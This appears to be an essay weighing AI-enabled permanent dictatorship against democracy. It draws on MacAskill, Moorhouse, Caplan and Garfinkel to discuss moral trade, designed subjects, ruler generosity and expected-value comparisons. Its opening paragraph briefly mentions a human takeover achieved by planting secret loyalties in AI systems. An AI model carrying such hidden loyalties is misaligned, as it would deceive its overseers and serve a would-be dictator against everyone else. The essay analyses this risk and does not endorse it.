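AI might change what kind of person takes power. A takeover that depended on technical foresight could favor cruel people less than one that required years of purging rivals. But anyone who planted secret loyalties in AI systems would still have to be willing to deceive nearly everyone around them. The worry about a leader's character is also weaker under party rule, since a committee can pass over a candidate it fears, and weakest where courts can stop a cruel leader from acting.

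Dictators can also avoid moral criticism, and MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against objections. A dictator with advanced AI could ask for the best arguments against his values, and might get better ones than any parliament could offer. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. A dictator could choose AI advisers in the same way.

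Democracies might lose some of this advantage too. If AI becomes extremely persuasive, public debate may reward the best persuasion system instead of the best argument. In that case, a ruler who sincerely wanted to improve his values, and used AI carefully to do it, could make more moral progress than a democracy. But this depends on the ruler wanting to find out that he is wrong.

### Trade between moral views

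MacAskill's other objection is that dictatorship prevents moral trade, in which people with different values make an exchange that they all think improves the world. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both prefer the result. Much larger trades may be possible in the distant future. People who want a pleasant version of ordinary life could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who want to create as much happiness as possible, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

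Suppose that a tenth of the population owns 10 of the world's 100 units of wealth and cares mostly about the welfare of digital minds. The rest do not care about it, and treating digital minds well would cost them 2 units. The minority offers them 3 units to do so, and they accept. A dictator who owned all 100 units and did not care about digital minds would have no reason to spend the 2 units, because nobody would have anything to offer him.

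This trade requires secure property and enforceable agreements more than it requires elections, so an unelected but constrained government might allow it. An oligarchy could allow some trade, but only on behalf of values that at least one of its members holds. If a share *s* of people hold a particular moral view, and *n* rulers are a random sample of the population, the chance that at least one of them holds it is

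$$P(\text{view represented}) = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If rulers were chosen at random from the population, the chance that at least one of them held a view shared by 1% of people would be 1% with a single ruler, about 7% with seven and over 99% with 500. Real rulers are not a random sample, and one sympathetic member may have little to bargain with, but the calculation shows why even a fairly small increase in the number of powerful people could matter.

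In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, recommended democracy and global governance as ways to encourage compromise. Caplan would accept democracy but fear global governance. They could both be right, since a world government might make agreements easier to enforce while its leaders shared power, but make trade impossible if one leader took all the power.

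Bargaining between independent powers also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a little extortion of this kind could destroy much of the future's value if some threats were carried out. A world dictator would have no rivals to make such threats, but a democratic world could get the same advantage if it found a reliable way to prevent extortion.

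### Subjects designed to approve

A ruler who could design most of his citizens, as MacAskill expects to be possible after AGI, could make them support him. A permanent dictatorship therefore need not be the police state people usually imagine, full of citizens who secretly hate it. Caplan raised the similar possibility that drugs or genetic engineering could make humans docile, and thought this might make totalitarian rule less violent.

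Approval of a government normally matters partly because it is evidence of how the government treats people. If people can criticise their government and most of them still support it, it is probably treating them fairly well. But if a ruler designs people who would approve of any government, they would support him whether he was kind or cruel, so their approval isn't evidence of how he treats them.

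Approval could also matter as a form of consent. A designed preference is not necessarily fake, since nobody chooses their first values, and parents and schools already try to shape them. But an ordinary child may grow up to reject what her parents taught her. Consent means little if whoever designed a person's preferences made refusal impossible, especially if the designer also benefits.

Whether the subjects' lives are good for them depends on what makes a life good. On a hedonist view, only how experiences feel matters, so a happy subject has a good life whatever the source of the happiness. The answer is similar if satisfying preferences is what matters, unless preferences implanted by someone else don't count. If autonomy matters in itself, losing freedom is a harm even if the subject never notices. Moorhouse and MacAskill think servitude might be bad even when digital minds perform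 it willingly and enjoy it.

It also matters whether the ruler alters existing people or creates new ones. Rewriting the minds of living opponents overrides values they already have, while creating minds that love him overrides no one's values, and those minds would not otherwise have existed. If a ruler designs his subjects' approval, that approval is a good reason to expect less misery than in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but a poor reason to think the regime is just. It would also remove the complaints that might have led someone to correct the regime's mistakes.

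### Why it might be tolerable

Garfinkel thinks his forecast is bad news for future people but doubts that it implies a dystopia. He has pointed out that most people today live under dictatorial governments, and that daily life in Hanoi, for example, does not feel like a catastrophe to the average resident. Growing wealth could improve people's lives even as politics got worse.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes every dictatorship resembles Stalin's, but it is less reassuring if we compare the future with what it could have been. If people everywhere always lived as people in Hanoi do now, most lives might be worth living, but humanity would miss almost everything that better technology and wiser choices could achieve.

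Wealth could also make rulers more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that people usually get less and less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, while their wish to help others fades more slowly. Suppose a ruler has wealth *W*, spends *c* on himself and gives away the rest, and that his satisfaction is

$$U = \ln c + a(W - c)$$

He does best by spending the first 1/*a* units on himself and giving away the rest. If he cares only slightly about others, so that *a* is 0.001, he keeps the first 1,000 units. He gives nothing if he has 1,000 units, half if he has 2,000, and 99.9% if he has a million.

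Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn from their wealth without reducing it. Rulers might be no more generous, and some of their selfish wishes may never run out, such as owning more galaxies or building more shrines to themselves. Even so, if the world economy became a million times larger, a ruler who spent 0.01% of it on other people would be spending 100 times today's entire world output. A selfish ruler could therefore leave the existing population very comfortable, but abundance would not protect people from a ruler who wanted them to suffer.

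Democracies can also make moral errors permanent. They give a voice to people who can speak for themselves but do much less for anyone else. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, many of them in democracies, and chickens have no political power. Digital minds designed never to complain could be in the same position. A majority might also ban things that a minority values enormously. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist could see as a ban on some of the best goods money can buy.

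Finally, a ruler might choose to reflect on his values or give up power. MacAskill accepts that this could happen, but he and Moorhouse doubt that a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering and pursuing what is truly valuable. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts disagreed. They think that if there are objective moral truths, these may seem so strange that people would rather not act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect different people to end up with the same values after reflection.

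This scepticism applies to voters as much as to dictators. A democratic world still has an advantage, because it needs only some people to reach good values and bargain for them, while a dictatorship needs one particular person to reach them. Rulers have occasionally given up power. Juan Carlos inherited Franco's authority in Spain in 1975 and helped turn the country into a democracy. But he was a successor facing strong public pressure for change, and a ruler with advanced AI might have no successor and face no such pressure.

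### What existing governments show

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tested how much individual rulers affect economic growth. It examined leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth tended to change after an autocrat died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but showed no clear change after the deaths of democratic leaders.

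Autocracy is therefore more of a gamble, and a ruler's death limits how long each gamble lasts. Suppose each autocrat is equally likely to make all the years of his rule 10 points better or all of them 10 points worse. If each rules for 20 years, 50 will rule in a thousand years, and their average effect will probably be within 3 points of zero. An immortal ruler would make the whole thousand years either 10 points better or 10 points worse.

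*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, found that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. *Income and Democracy* examined the reverse, whether income affects democracy. The extra growth comes partly from better schooling and health, which make workers more productive, so this advantage may disappear when machines do the work.

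Caplan notes that competing governments have to treat their citizens well to keep people and capital from leaving. A government with an automated economy would lose little if its people left. People in many present-day autocracies live fairly comfortably, which supports Garfinkel's point, but that may be because their rulers still need them.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it can lose elections. In authoritarian China, by contrast, the Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million people, according to Caplan. Sen also noted that democratic India had prevented famines since independence but had not ended widespread malnutrition, so democracy may be better at preventing dramatic disasters than less visible ones.

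Famine will matter less if AI makes food abundant, but Sen's explanation could apply to other harms. A dictator might use AI to learn about suffering that officials would once have hidden from him. That would solve the information problem, but he would still have no election to lose if he ignored the suffering.

None of these findings distinguishes well between kinds of authoritarian government. The result about leaders' deaths probably applies most to personal dictatorships, where one person's decisions matter most. An unelected government with a free press and independent courts might share much of democracy's ability to notice disasters, though its leaders would have less to fear from ignoring them.

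### How much depends on the worst outcomes

The worst outcomes could occur even without a sadistic ruler. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an oppressive state could deny rights to digital minds capable of suffering and harm them by using them for national goals. 80,000 Hours doesn't think such outcomes are particularly likely, but there could be far more digital minds than people, so even a small chance could matter a great deal.

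Suppose that a good democratic future is worth 100, an ordinary authoritarian one is worth 60, and human extinction is worth 0. Each kind of government also has some chance *q* of leading to a horrific future worth −*H*. If *M* is the value of the ordinary outcome, then

$$EV = (1 - q)M - qH$$

In the table, the chance of the horrific outcome is 5% under authoritarian rule and 1% under democracy. All these numbers are invented.

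| Value of the horrific outcome | Authoritarian future | Democratic future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 99 | 42 |
| −100 | 52 | 98 | 46 |
| −1,000 | 7 | 89 | 82 |
| −10,000 | −443 | −1 | 442 |

If the worst outcome is no worse than extinction, authoritarian rule is a serious loss but still much better than extinction. If the worst outcome is below −1,140, authoritarian rule is worse than extinction on average, even though 95% of authoritarian futures are fairly good. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone could reject that claim about most authoritarian futures and still accept that they are worse than extinction on average.

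How bad the worst outcome is depends partly on ethics. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. On that view, a future with as much suffering as the good democratic future has happiness would be worth between −400 and −1,000, and the average authoritarian future between 37 and 7, which is still better than extinction.

The result can also reverse if rival powers in a democratic world are likely to carry out terrible threats. The chance of the horrific outcome might then be 5% in that world and only 1% under a world dictator. Authoritarian rule would then be better on average if the horrific outcome were worth less than −890. Someone who prefers democracy to avoid the worst outcomes therefore has to believe that unchecked rulers are more likely to cause them than rival powers are.

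The choice between democracy and an unelected but constrained government could matter much less. If such a government had the same 1% chance of horror as democracy and its ordinary outcome were worth 90, it would be about 10 points worse than democracy, however bad the horrific outcome was.
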